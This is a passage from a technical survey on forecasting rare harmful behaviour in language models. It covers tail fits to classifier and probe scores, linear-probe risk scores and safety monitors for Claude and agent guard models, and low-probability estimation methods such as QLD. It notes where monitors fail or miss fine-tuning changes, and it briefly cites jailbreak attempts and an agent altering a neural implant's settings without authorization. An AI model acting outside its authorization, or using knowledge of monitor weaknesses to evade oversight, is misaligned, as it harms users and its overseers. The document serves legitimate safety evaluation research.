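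| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | −0.80 | 1 in 89,100 | 1 in 9,000 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | −0.98 | 1 in 980,100 | 1 in 9,900 |

The forecast is off by a factor of 2 at 0.5 and a factor of 99 at 0.99. It also implies that 1 query in 10,000 has an output above 1, which is impossible. An exponential fit to the margins would match every row.

The derivation also shows that a tail index on the sigmoid scale can measure the spread of the margins rather than the shape of their tail, because 1/λ is the average amount by which margins exceed a threshold. If one probe's margins are exactly twice another's, the two probes rank every query identically and their margins have the same ξ, but at low outputs on the sigmoid scale, the first probe's apparent tail index is twice as large. The size of a probe's weights depends partly on training settings, such as the penalty on large weights,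 so those settings could make a tail look heavier without any change in the model under test.

The choice between unbounded scales also matters. The ψ scale of Jones and colleagues is nearly the same as the logit scale for probabilities close to 1, but not for small ones. If the logit has an exponential tail with λ = 1, then ψ has a local tail index of about 0.14 at a probability of 0.001. Extrapolating along a straight line in ψ would then give forecasts that are too low.

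### Toxicity scores before and after a logit transform

Luca Zhou's *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* provides the clearest measurement of this effect on text from language models. Zhou tested whether ξ could distinguish models with similar average toxicity, both across all completions and in the worst tenth. Four open-weight models each completed 30,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence beginnings that can lead to toxic text. Detoxify, a separate text classifier, gave each completion a toxicity probability between 0 and 1.

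Zhou first fitted the generalized Pareto distribution to the raw probabilities above the 95th percentile, then converted them to logits and fitted the distribution again. The table gives the logit results at the 99th percentile, where Zhou reports the main comparison.

| Model | ξ of probabilities, 95th percentile | ξ of logits, 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.907 | −0.004 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.976 | −0.055 |
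| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.934 | −0.099 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1.210 | −0.179 |

On the probability scale, all four models' scores seem to have very heavy tails, although a probability can't exceed 1. A goodness-of-fit test rejected the generalized Pareto distribution for three of the models. On the logit scale, the tails are roughly exponential or slightly lighter, and the test did not reject any of the four fits. The average toxicity score was around 0.003, so the 95th percentile was probably in the low range where the sigmoid makes an exponential tail look heavy. An exponential logit tail with a rate λ near 1 would explain apparent shape parameters near 1.

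The two columns use different thresholds, so they do not isolate the effect of the scale. For Mistral-Nemo, the two scales can be compared at the same threshold, the 99th percentile, where ξ was −1.01 for probabilities and −0.18 for logits. The −1.01 comes from scores piling up at the ceiling. Of the model's exceedances, 14% were above 0.9 and 9% were above 0.95. Detoxify gave scores between 0.995 and 0.998 to a violent threat, a sports fan's rant and a quoted argument, which all contain swearing but otherwise have little in common. Zhou shows that when many scores sit at an upper limit, the fitted ξ approaches −1 as the threshold approaches that limit. In that case, ξ reflects the classifier's ceiling rather than the severity of the text.

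The logit results also have weaknesses. Zhou chose the 99th percentile as the threshold after seeing the data, and it leaves about 300 exceedances per model, fewer than the 500 the study's rules require. The main finding, that no pair of models passed all of Zhou's tests at any of five thresholds, is less affected by these problems. The only pair with similar enough averages differed in ξ by 0.095, just below the minimum difference of 0.10 that Zhou had set in advance, so a real difference of about that size remains possible.

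### How much data a tail index needs

A pilot for the same study found a large effect that disappeared with more data. Zhou added random noise to the input of Qwen2.5-3B and compared the toxicity tail with and without it, using 2,000 prompts for each condition. The estimated ξ rose by 0.28, from 0.69 to 0.97, and the fits passed the goodness-of-fit test. With 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916. The pilot had only 100 exceedances per condition, which gives the difference a standard error of about 0.26, so chance alone would often produce a gap as large as the pilot's.

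The standard-error formula gives the number of exceedances needed to compare two tails. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the 5% significance level, each condition needs at least

k = 15.7·(1 + ξ)²/Δ²

When ξ is near 0, detecting a difference of 0.10 in ξ between conditions requires about 1,570 exceedances per condition. That is 31,400 prompts per condition with a threshold at the 95th percentile, or 157,000 at the 99th. Detecting a difference of 0.05 requires four times as many. Fitting sigmoid outputs can require still more, because the number needed is proportional to (1 + ξ)², which quadruples when ξ goes from 0 to 1.

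These figures are minimums for Zhou's procedure, which also requires that the two confidence intervals not overlap and that the estimated difference exceed 0.10. In simulations with about 1,500 exceedances, the procedure detected a true difference of 0.15 in 90% of trials and a true difference of 0.10 in about 46%.

The same uncertainty in ξ affects a forecast for a single model, even though it doesn't require comparing two tails. The Gumbel-tail method can work with ten points because it fixes ξ at 0 on the ψ scale, but it cannot correct for the error if that value is wrong.

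### Checking several thresholds

If the generalized Pareto distribution holds above a threshold u, it also holds above every higher threshold v, with the same shape ξ and a scale of σ + ξ(v − u), where σ is the scale at u. An evaluator can therefore repeat the fit at several thresholds and check whether ξ stays roughly constant. Zhou requires ξ to change by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves by two percentile points in either direction, although the 0.05 limit has no theoretical basis.

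This check prevented a false positive. At the 97th percentile on the logit scale, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B differed in ξ by 0.139, their confidence intervals did not overlap, and the pair passed every other test. No pair passed at the other four thresholds. Across a wider range of thresholds, the standard deviation of each model's estimate was between 0.11 and 0.19, so the difference of 0.139 was within the normal variation.

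Zhou's main results use a threshold at the 99th percentile, so the stability check could not have included a threshold two percentile points higher. Estimates from nearby thresholds also share most of their data. Belzile and Davison find them strongly correlated, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks. They recommend examining the forecast as well as ξ. In their rainfall data from Padua, the maximum-likelihood estimate of ξ varied considerably with the threshold, but the forecast of the 100-year rainfall hardly changed because changes in σ offset those in ξ.

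Some tails fit poorly even on a suitable scale. Zhou also scored the same completions by their average surprise per token under Qwen2.5-3B. This score has no upper limit, so it avoids the ceiling problem, but the goodness-of-fit test still rejected the generalized Pareto distribution for every model at all three thresholds Zhou tried. The highest scores came from several populations of unusual text, such as fragments of JavaScript, strange instructions and a stray end marker, and one smooth curve did not describe the mixture. The same could happen to a probe if its highest margins come from odd formatting or a rare language.

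### Fitting the margin of a probe

These results favor fitting the tail to a probe's raw margins, before the sigmoid is applied, and repeating the fit at several thresholds. Forecasts can still be reported as sigmoid outputs because the sigmoid is monotone, so applying it to a quantile of the margins gives the same quantile of the outputs. For example, if the forecast margin for the one-in-a-million query is 6, the forecast sigmoid output is 0.998.

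Applying Zhou's result to probes relies on an argument rather than a measurement. Detoxify is an external classifier that reads finished text, while a probe reads the activations of the model under test. Both use the same sigmoid function, so a probe's outputs will be distorted in the same way if its margins have an exponential tail. This has to be tested, and the answer may differ between probes, layers and sets of queries.

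Reward models are a closer comparison because they are trained to score the quality of a reply, usually as a linear function of the final activation and without a sigmoid. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examined the tail of scores from one such model, Starling 7B-alpha. On 16,000 texts from a chat model, the scores were approximately normal, with no sign of a heavy tail. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the tail was heavier than a normal distribution's, and the data were consistent with either a light or a heavy tail. The reward model was the same in both tests, so the shape of the tail depended on the inputs. A probe's tail index would likewise apply only to the distribution of queries used to estimate it.

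Raw scores may also level off without any formal limit. Schwarzer and Niekum applied the ψ transform, which removes the ceiling at 1, to Detoxify scores for WildChat conversations. The transformed tail still looked bounded, and forecasts for 50,000 scores based on 5,000 were too high by about three times the amount expected from the method's built-in bias. The suspected but unconfirmed cause is that the scores have a maximum, as with their offensive-word scores. If probe margins flatten in the same way beyond the range of a test set, an exponential fit will overestimate the highest scores, and a stability check on the test set may not reveal the error.

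## Turning a linear probe into a risk score

Which queries get the highest probe margins depends on choices the evaluator makes beforehand, including where to read the activations, what label to train on, and how to combine the margins of many tokens into one number.

### Building the probe

The evaluator starts with labeled examples, such as queries marked 1 if they led to the behavior and 0 if they did not. The model processes each example once, and the evaluator saves the activation a at a chosen layer and token position. Logistic regression then finds the weights w and the constant b that minimize

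loss = −Σ [y·log σ(m) + (1 − y)·log(1 − σ(m))]

where m = w·a + b is the margin, σ is the sigmoid and y is the label. Evaluators usually add a penalty on large weights, so that the probe doesn't fit accidents of the training set. After training, a forecaster keeps m and drops the sigmoid, because the tail of the margins is easier to extrapolate.

Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, built a probe of this kind to detect unsafe behavior by AI agents. Each example was a trajectory, the full record of an agent's instructions, tool calls and results. They tried every layer of Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with 36 layers, and got the best validation score at layer 22 (80.9 out of 100, against 79.0 at the final layer). For each trajectory, they joined the activation at the last token to the average activation over all tokens. This gives 5,120 numbers, so the probe has 5,121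 parameters including the constant.

The best layer to probe varies from model to model. *Learning to Stay Safe* (Goel, Maji and Mazumder, 2026) therefore computes a score at each layer and takes the average or maximum. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) joins the activations from all layers into one long vector, and its probe performed worse with fewer layers.

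The probe can score either a query or a single reply, depending on the token position where the evaluator applies it. At the last token of the prompt, it gives one score per query, before the model has written anything. If the evaluator applies the probe to the tokens of a reply instead, the score is for that sampled reply, and another reply to the same query may score differently. The evaluator then has to generate the reply but still doesn't need a separate grader.

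Logistic regression has thousands of weights to adjust, so it can separate its training examples more widely than new ones. The forecaster should therefore fit the tail to queries not used to train the probe.

### The label determines what the score measures

A probe for "harmfulness" may measure whether a prompt looks harmful, whether a reply is harmful, or how likely the model is to produce a harmful reply. Only the last two concern the model's behavior, and a paper's description of its probe does not always match the labels.

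Goel and colleagues trained a probe on the activation at the last prompt token and reported an AUROC above 0.9. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. They describe the probe's output as the probability that the input will elicit a harmful response, but they labeled each training instruction as harmful or harmless regardless of how the model responded. The harmful instructions came mostly from collections of attack prompts, and the harmless ones from ordinary instructions and math problems.

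Goel and colleagues' other results show that such a label has little to do with behavior. When they tested Llama-3.1-8B on harmful prompts, the attack success rate was 0.33%. After they fine-tuned the model on 300 harmful examples, it was 96.9%. The probe uses activations from a frozen copy of the original model, so each prompt would get the same score before and after fine-tuning, and a forecast based on these scores would miss the nearly 300-fold increase. Fixed scores suit the probe's purpose, which is to limit how far fine-tuning changes the model on risky examples.

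In a separate check, Goel and colleagues ran the probe on activations from generated replies and found a rank correlation of 0.95 between its scores and human ratings of harm. This supports using the probe to assess existing replies, but it doesn't show that the score at the last prompt token predicts whether the model will comply.

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic labeled the whole exchange, prompt and reply together. They avoided most of the labeling work by having a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4 assign each exchange a probability of harm, and they trained the probe to reproduce that probability. A probe trained this way will also learn the classifier's systematic mistakes.

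Even when training examples are labeled by the reply, a probe may respond mainly to the request. Harmful replies usually follow harmful requests, so a probe can do well in training by recognizing the request alone. Jiao and Anderson describe a case where a patient asks an agent to optimize the settings of a neural implant, and the agent changes them without authorization. The probe's output was already 0.81 after the request, before the agent acted. They point out that the same evidence appears in trajectories that end in a refusal.

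A better test holds the situation fixed and varies the behavior. Jiao and Anderson assembled 258 pairs in which an agent faced the same scenario with the same tools but produced harmful content in only one case. At the best layer of Qwen3-4B, a direction estimated from the other pairs ranked the harmful member higher in 73% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. This is much weaker than a reader would expect from an AUROC above 0.9, and the paired comparison is closer to what a forecaster needs to know.

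A probe trained on labels for one kind of harm may not work for another. Jiao and Anderson distinguish harmful content from unsafe tool use, such as making a payment when the user only asked for a review. The directions for the two in activation space were nearly perpendicular. In one test, they removed the component common to both and trained a separate readout for each. The readouts had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78 on their own kind of harm and a worse-than-chance 0.30 to 0.37 on the other. A forecast meant to cover both kinds of harm therefore needs training labels for both.

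### Training on the elicitation probability

The most direct target for a forecast is the elicitation probability p. The evaluator can sample k replies to each training query, measure the fraction p̂ that show the behavior, and replace y with p̂ in the loss. This trains σ(m) to approximate p as closely as a linear probe can.

In principle, training needs only one sampled reply per query. That reply's label is 1 with probability p, so the best prediction from the prompt alone is p. More replies per query only reduce the noise. Unlike the Gumbel-tail fit, this training can also use queries with no hits.

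Rare behaviors produce very few positive labels. If the average p is 1 in 100,000, then 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries will yield about 10 positive labels in a million replies, far too few to fit 5,121 parameters. The evaluator would have to train the probe on queries that elicit the behavior more often, then assume that the same direction ranks ordinary queries correctly. For a p of one in a million, that assumption would be the only basis for the probe's output.

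Researchers have already used a model's activations to predict properties of its possible outputs. Kossen and colleagues introduced semantic entropy probes in 2024 to predict how much a model's sampled answers would vary in meaning. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) trained probes on a prompt's activations to predict features of the eventual reply.

### Combining many tokens into one score

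A 500-token reply has 500 margins, one per token. The forecaster needs a single score for each reply, and how the margins are combined can change which replies rank highest.

Cunningham and colleagues use a probe to monitor Claude's replies, as the model writes them, for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A single flag blocks the rest of the reply, so one spurious spike in the margin could cut off a harmless answer. To prevent this, they train the probe on the average margin of the last 16 tokens. In use, they replace this average with an exponential moving average, which blends each new margin into a running value and requires storing only that one number. Because one flag is enough to block a reply, the reply's effective score is its highest smoothed margin.

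They also changed the loss. The label applies to the whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score at every token. Consider two exchanges that begin with the same harmless passage, after which only one turns harmful. An ordinary loss would push the probe's output toward 0.5 throughout the common passage, even though nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the loss at position t by

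w_t = exp(z_t/τ) / Σ exp(z_s/τ)

where z_t is the smoothed margin at position t, the sum runs over all positions s in the exchange, and τ controls how strongly the highest margins dominate. They use τ = 1, so a position with a margin of 2 gets about 400 times the weight of one with a margin of −4. Harmless passages hardly count, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange is costly.

This loss is useful to a forecaster because it concentrates training on the highest margins, which are the ones that reach the tail. In tests on jailbreaks, smoothing and weighting each reduced the share of attacks that got through, and using both reduced it the most.

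The invented example below compares the average margin, the highest single margin and the highest 16-token average for three 200-token replies.

| Margins in the reply | Average of all tokens | Highest token | Highest 16-token average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token at 8, the rest at −4 | −3.94 | 8 | −3.25 |
| 16 tokens in a row at 2, the rest at −4 | −3.52 | 2 | 2 |
| Every token at −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

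The full average gives the highest score to the reply that is mildly suspicious throughout, the maximum to the reply with an isolated spike, and the 16-token average to the reply with a short harmful passage.

The method also affects the shape of the tail. Suppose that the margins of 16 tokens are independent and each has an exponential tail. Their average has a tail index of 0 in the limit, but at the 99th percentile its local index is about −0.08, so a fit there would wrongly suggest an upper bound. If all 16 margins were always equal, averaging would change nothing. Real margins fall between these two cases because neighboring tokens share most of their context. Averaging does not remove a heavy tail, since one very large margin can still dominate the average.

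Taking the maximum has a simpler effect. If S(x) is the fraction of token margins above x and the T margins in a reply are independent, then

P(highest margin > x) = 1 − (1 − S(x))^T ≈ T·S(x)

for high x. Angell and colleagues use the same reasoning for the worst of n queries. An exponential tail with rate λ keeps its shape and moves up by log(T)/λ. For 1,000 tokens and λ = 1, that is 6.9.

Because of the factor T, longer replies have more chances to score high. If every token had the same risk, a reply ten times as long would be about ten times as likely to pass a high threshold. The top scores might then belong mostly to long replies rather than dangerous ones. Also, if an evaluator cuts test replies off at 500 tokens, 5,000-token replies could pass the threshold up to ten times as often as the evaluator estimates.

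Dependence between tokens weakens this effect. *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (2025) summarizes the standard theory of maxima, which starts from independent draws, but high margins in a reply tend to come in runs. If each run lasts about ten tokens, the reply has roughly a tenth as many separate chances of a high margin. Smoothing lengthens the runs, since adjacent 16-token windows share 15 tokens. A forecaster can avoid modeling this dependence by computing one score per reply and fitting the tail to those scores, provided test replies are as long as deployed ones.

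### Probes and output-based scores on the same data

The value of reading a model's activations depends on how much information they add to its outputs. Jiao and Anderson tested this on guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. They compared a score from a guard's activations with a continuous score from the same guard's output, the logit for "unsafe" minus the logit for "safe".

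One study used 180 pairs of trajectories with identical messages and final actions, differing only in the description of the tool that the agent called. In one pair, the agent logs in to a social media account with a username and password, and in the unsafe version the tool's description no longer shows which field takes the password. The output scores of all three guard models ranked these pairs no better than chance. A direction in the guards' activations ranked up to 94% of them correctly, and up to 98% in general-purpose models. In Qwen3-4B, this fell to 54% when the same edit was made to a tool that the agent never called, so the direction was not simply detecting a damaged description.

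This is good evidence that activations can contain a distinction that the output loses. It is less clear evidence that probes make better scores in general, because the researchers estimated the direction from other examples of the same edit but did not use such examples to adjust the guards' outputs.

Their larger comparison covers six benchmarks of agent behavior and has the same complication. The table gives macro-F1 on a scale from 0 to 100. This metric combines precision and recall into a score for each class, then averages the two scores. AgentDoG is the best of the three guards.

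| System | Tested on held-out trajectories | Tested on benchmarks left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG, as released | 62.3 | 61.1 |
| AgentDoG, threshold adjusted per benchmark | 65.5 | not reported |
| Probe on Qwen3-4B | 80.7 | 62.6 |
| Probe on Llama-3.1-8B | 81.6 | 58.3 |
| Qwen3-4B after fine-tuning, own output | 84.2 | not reported |
| Probe on the fine-tuned Qwen3-4B | 84.3 | not reported |

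The probe's lead of 18 points over AgentDoG shrinks to 1.5 when the probe is trained without data from the benchmark, and the probe on Llama falls behind. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the probe's training data, the model's own output did as well as a probe on its activations. Most of the original gap therefore seems to come from training on similar data. Readouts that combine several probes or layers did somewhat better, reaching 65.7 on unseen benchmarks. The plain probe's clearest advantage is that it trains about one millionth as many parameters as full fine-tuning.

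*Prefix Probing* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) computes a continuous score from output probabilities without sampling any replies. It uses five typical openings of a refusal, such as "I can't help", and five of a cooperative answer, such as "Sure". For each query, it computes the log-probability per token that the model assigns to each opening. The score is the average for the refusal openings minus the average for the cooperative ones. Because the model has already processed the query, the extra computation takes a few milliseconds.

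For all eight models tested, this output score did better on five datasets of harmful and harmless prompts than a small classifier trained on hidden states. With Llama-3.1-8B, for example, its average F1 was 82.6, against 73.3 for the classifier. The comparison somewhat favored the output score, because Yang and colleagues chose the openings using 60 prompts from the training portion of one of the five datasets but trained the classifier only on other datasets. Still, a probe's score is not automatically better than an output score just because it comes from inside the model.

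A serious drawback of the prefix score for forecasting is that it is highest where the model is most inclined to refuse. The top 0.01% would therefore consist of queries that the model will almost certainly refuse. Reversing the sign would put ordinary harmless requests at the top instead. The dangerous queries are harmful requests that the model is inclined to answer, so finding them requires information about both the harmfulness of the request and the model's inclination to refuse. Yang and colleagues found that such cases are not negligible. For about 5% of the harmful prompts in one dataset, models recognized the prompt as unsafe when asked about it but gave a toxic reply when given the prompt alone.

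Cunningham and colleagues compared their probe with separate classifiers that read the text of the exchange. They set each threshold so that 0.1% of WildChat conversations would be refused, then tested about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break the safeguards. The probe missed fewer successful attacks than the smallest classifier and nearly matched one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The probe and the text classifiers made different errors, so averaging the probe's margin with a classifier's logit worked better than either alone.

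The probe needs so little computation that scoring all traffic is practical. A probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs an estimated 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. In a month-long trial on production traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, and the combined system flagged 0.05% for refusal. A forecaster with access to such a system would have millions of probe scores without generating any extra replies.

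### Why AUROC says little about the top 0.01%

AUROC gives equal weight to every pair of a positive and a negative example. Nearly all of those pairs involve a negative from the bulk of the distribution, so the ranking at the very top hardly affects the result. Suppose that 10 of a million queries are dangerous, and compare two probes:

| | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| Where the dangerous queries rank | All 10 just below the top 10,000 harmless queries | Nine above every harmless query, one below them all |
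| AUROC | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Dangerous queries in the top 0.01% | 0 | 9 |

Probe A has the better AUROC, yet its tail contains nothing but harmless queries.

If the margins of dangerous and harmless queries both followed normal distributions with equal spread, AUROC would determine the whole ranking. At a threshold that 1 in 10,000 harmless queries exceeds, about 3% of dangerous queries would score above the threshold with an AUROC of 0.90, and about a third with an AUROC of 0.99. But this calculation assumes the shape of the tail, which the forecaster is trying to find out.

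Including math problems among the negative examples can raise AUROC without making the probe any better at the hard cases, because math problems are easy to tell apart from requests for weapons. In real traffic, the highest-scoring harmless queries will probably come from groups like chemistry homework, crime fiction and security research.

Yes-or-no labels also cause a problem for forecasting. A query with an elicitation probability of 1 in 100 and one with a probability of 1 in a billion will usually both be labeled negative after a single reply. Ranking the first above the second then barely raises AUROC, although the first contributes ten million times as much to the behavior rate.

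Most test sets are too small to examine the far tail. Jiao and Anderson's test set contains 1,900 trajectories, so the top 0.01% would be less than one trajectory. Cunningham and colleagues use a refusal rate of 0.1% for comparison, which is still ten times 0.01%.

*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) derives a bound that shows how much data a reliable threshold can require. An evaluator scores m safe examples and sets the threshold so that a fraction q of them exceed it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true false-positive rate is then no higher than

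q + √(log(2/δ)/(2m))

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the second term is 1.36%, or 136 times a target of 0.01%. Reducing it to the target would take about 184 million examples.

The bound requires so many examples partly because it holds for all thresholds at once. If an evaluator instead sets the threshold at the highest score in a sample of safe queries, the reasoning behind the rule of three applies, and about 30,000 safe queries are enough to show with 95% confidence that at most 1 in 10,000 scores higher. Neither calculation limits how many dangerous queries fall below the threshold. A more useful test would report the share of dangerous queries that score above the 99.99th percentile of safe ones, which requires a large sample of safe queries and a varied set of dangerous ones.

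### The missing test of a probe's tail

Literature searches have found no study that fits an extreme-value tail to linear-probe scores. Existing tail fits use either output-based scores, as in the work of Jones and colleagues, or separate scoring models, as in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*. Most work on probes concerns detection, which needs only a threshold. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), for example, found that calibrating one threshold on a warning signal is a simple and effective way to monitor a model, but cautions that the quality of the signal limits the monitor's performance.

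Part of the missing test would take little compute because it needs no sampled replies. A researcher could fit the tail of a pre-generation probe's margins on 10,000 queries, forecast the margin that one query in a million exceeds, and check the forecast on several million more. This would show whether the tail can be extrapolated. To find out whether the forecast margins correspond to actual behavior, the researcher would need to sample many replies to the highest-scoring queries and to a random selection of the others, because a poor probe could give most of the dangerous queries lower scores.

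## Extrapolating from final-layer activations

Activation extrapolation needs no calibration curve, because the output layer exactly defines the event whose probability is being estimated. Wu and Hilton introduced the method in a paper that appeared in October 2024 and at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025. They picked target tokens whose true probability of getting the highest logit was between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Within their limit of about 65,536 model calls per token, ordinary sampling would produce the most common target 0.66 times on average and the rarest 0.00007 times.

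### A normal curve for the logit gap

The simpler of their two extrapolation methods is Gaussian Logit Difference, or GLD. For each sampled query, GLD records the gap between the target token's logit and the largest logit:

Δ = z_target − max z_i

The gap is 0 when the target wins and negative otherwise. GLD computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the gaps and treats the gaps as normally distributed. It then estimates the probability that the target wins as Φ(μ/σ), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. ARC explains that in practice the team used a slightly different formula based on the height of the normal curve, which behaves almost the same way in the tail.

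With 65,536 samples, the mean and standard deviation are accurate to well under 1%, so almost all the error comes from the assumed shape of the distribution. If the average gap is 7 standard deviations below zero, a normal distribution gives the target a probability of about 1 in 780 billion. A logistic distribution, another symmetrical bell curve, gives about 3 in a million with the same mean and standard deviation. In either case, the sample would probably contain no win.

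This problem led to the second method. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on the project, Hilton (2025) recalls that the team first modeled the logits as normally distributed and found that the bulk of the distribution did not predict its tails. Most of that model's benefit came from splitting each activation into two pieces, so the team kept the split and dropped the normality assumption.

### Quadratic Logit Decomposition

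Quadratic Logit Decomposition, or QLD, starts with n sampled queries and the final activation v of each, just before the matrix that produces the logits. It first whitens the activations, which means changing coordinates so that every entry has mean 0 and variance 1 and no two entries are correlated. If μ is the mean activation, Σ is the covariance matrix and A is a matrix with AAᵀ = Σ, the whitened activation is

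u = A⁻¹(v − μ)

Next, QLD chooses a unit vector d for the target token. This vector points from the origin to the closest whitened activation that would give the target the largest logit. If the whitened activations were normally distributed, this point would be the most likely activation that produces the token.

Each activation then splits into a part along d and a remainder:

a = (d·u)d and b = u − a

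The two parts are uncorrelated for any choice of d, because the covariance of whitened activations is the identity matrix I. The covariance of d·u with b is dᵀI(I − ddᵀ) = dᵀ − dᵀ = 0.

QLD now treats the parts as independent. It combines the a from every sample with the b from every sample, which turns n real activations into n² synthetic ones. The estimate is the fraction of synthetic activations that make the target win:

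estimate = (number of pairs (i, j) for which aᵢ + bⱼ produces the target) / n²

The evaluator can avoid checking every pair separately, which would be slow. A pair produces the target token if the target's logit exceeds those of all 48,261 other tokens, and each of these conditions is a linear inequality. For a fixed b, each inequality sets a lower or upper limit on the position along d, so the positions that satisfy all of them form a single interval. The evaluator can sort the n positions once, then look up how many fall within the interval for each b.

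A sample of 65,536 activations gives about 4.3 billion combinations, so the smallest nonzero estimate is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. These combinations contain much less information than 4.3 billion independent samples would. Suppose the target wins only when a has a property found in 1 of 3,000 queries and b has another equally rare property. The sample will contain about 22 examples of each, which combine into about 480 winning pairs, for an estimate close to the true 1 in 9 million. But if the outcome depends only on a, and only 1 query in 9 million has a suitable a, the sample will almost certainly contain none and the estimate will be 0. ARC therefore says that QLD works well only if the parts are independent and each contributes about equally to the outcome.

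QLD can also reuse one set of model calls for many target tokens, because the sampled activations don't depend on the target. Only the direction and the counting have to be redone for each token.

### Four activations and sixteen combinations

A toy example shows both what recombination can achieve and how it can fail. There are three tokens, and activations have two entries, which become coordinates a and b after whitening. The target token's logit is a, and the other two tokens have logits 0.5 + b and 0.5 − b, so the target has the highest logit when a > 0.5 + |b|. The point on this region's boundary closest to the origin is a = 0.5, b = 0, so d points along the first coordinate.

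| Raw activation | a (target's logit) | b | Best rival's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2.4) | 1 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| (1, −0.4) | 1 | −1.4 | 1.9 |
| (−1, −0.8) | −1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| (−1, −1.2) | −1 | −0.2 | 0.7 |

The raw entries are correlated. Subtracting the first from the second gives b. The pair (a, b) is white because both coordinates have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is (1.4 − 1.4 − 0.2 + 0.2)/4 = 0.

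The target loses in all four samples, so ordinary sampling estimates its probability as 0. QLD pairs the a from each sample with the b from every sample, which gives 16 combinations, including some that did not occur. Two samples have a = 1 and two have b = ±0.2. The target wins by 1 to 0.7 in the four combinations that pair these values, and loses in the other 12. QLD's estimate is therefore 4/16, or 25%.

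If a and b are independent, 25% is the best estimate these samples can give, and they contain no wins only by chance. But in the table, the absolute value of b is always large when a is 1 and always small when a is −1. If this reflects how the model works, the target can never win and the true probability is 0. Zero correlation doesn't rule this out, because the positive and negative values of b cancel in the covariance. Uncorrelated parts are guaranteed to be independent only under stronger conditions, such as when they are jointly normal.

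QLD can also underestimate the probability. Suppose the same values had been paired differently, with b = ±0.2 when a is 1 and b = ±1.4 when a is −1. The target would then have won in two of the four samples, but QLD would still have estimated 25%.

### The presumption of independence

Mathematicians have long treated two quantities as independent when nobody has found a connection between them. *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Wu, 2025), an undergraduate thesis, illustrates this shortcut with twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2. A number near N is prime with a probability of about 1/log N. If we treat "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent events, there should be about N/(log N)² twin primes below N. This estimate grows without limit, which is a good reason to believe that there are infinitely many twin primes, although nobody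 has proved it.

In Wu's other example, which he credits to Mark Xu, the shortcut fails badly. There are 9⁸¹ ways to fill a Sudoku grid with digits, and each of its 27 rows, columns and boxes has about a 1 in 1,070 chance of containing every digit once. Multiplying these chances as if they were independent gives a prediction of 0.00003 valid grids. Starting from grids whose boxes are already correct, and assuming independence only for the rows and columns, raises the prediction to about 15,000. The true number is about 7 × 10²¹.

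QLD assumes independence only between a and b. Each b is taken whole from a real activation, which preserves any dependence among its 511 dimensions. QLD therefore assumes less independence than the Sudoku calculation, but it doesn't measure how much the remaining assumption affects the estimate for a given token.

### Two ways to search for the token

Wu and Hilton compared these methods with two forms of importance sampling. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) changes the probability of each input token separately. At position i, it multiplies a token's ordinary probability by exp(s/T), where s is the token's average effect on the target's logit, estimated from gradients, and T controls how strongly ITGIS favors tokens that raise that logit. ITGIS misses interactions between tokens, as when the target's logit is high only if the last two input tokens are the same. Metropolis–Hastings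 Importance Sampling (MHIS) can capture these because it weights each whole query by exp(z_target/T). MHIS can't sample from that distribution directly, so it takes a random walk through possible queries, replacing one token at a time. It uses gradients to propose replacements, an idea taken from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an automated jailbreaking method.

### How the benchmark scores an estimate

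Wu and Hilton tested transformers with 1, 2 and 4 layers on eight input distributions, in which every token position is independent of the others. One consists of hexadecimal characters, another of English words in random order, and a third of "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by capital letters and punctuation. They chose 256 target tokens for each combination of model and distribution, except that the hexadecimal inputs had only 159 for the 2-layer model and 135 for the 4-layer model. That makes about 5,900 estimates per method. They developed the methods on four of the distributions and held out the other four until the methods were final.

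The true probabilities are estimated from 2³² random samples per distribution and model, so they have sampling error too. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁵ appears about 43,000 times in those samples, but one with a probability of 10⁻⁹ appears about four times. The estimates for the rarest targets are therefore uncertain by about 50%.

To compare estimates across four orders of magnitude, Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss. If the true probability is p and the estimate is q, the loss is

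p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

ARC's blog post swaps p and q, but reporting the mean minimizes the expected loss only in the order used here. The loss depends on the ratio between p and q and penalizes underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

| Estimate | Loss |
|---|---|
| 100 times too low | 94.4 |
| 10 times too low | 6.7 |
| Exact | 0 |
| 10 times too high | 1.4 |
| 100 times too high | 3.6 |

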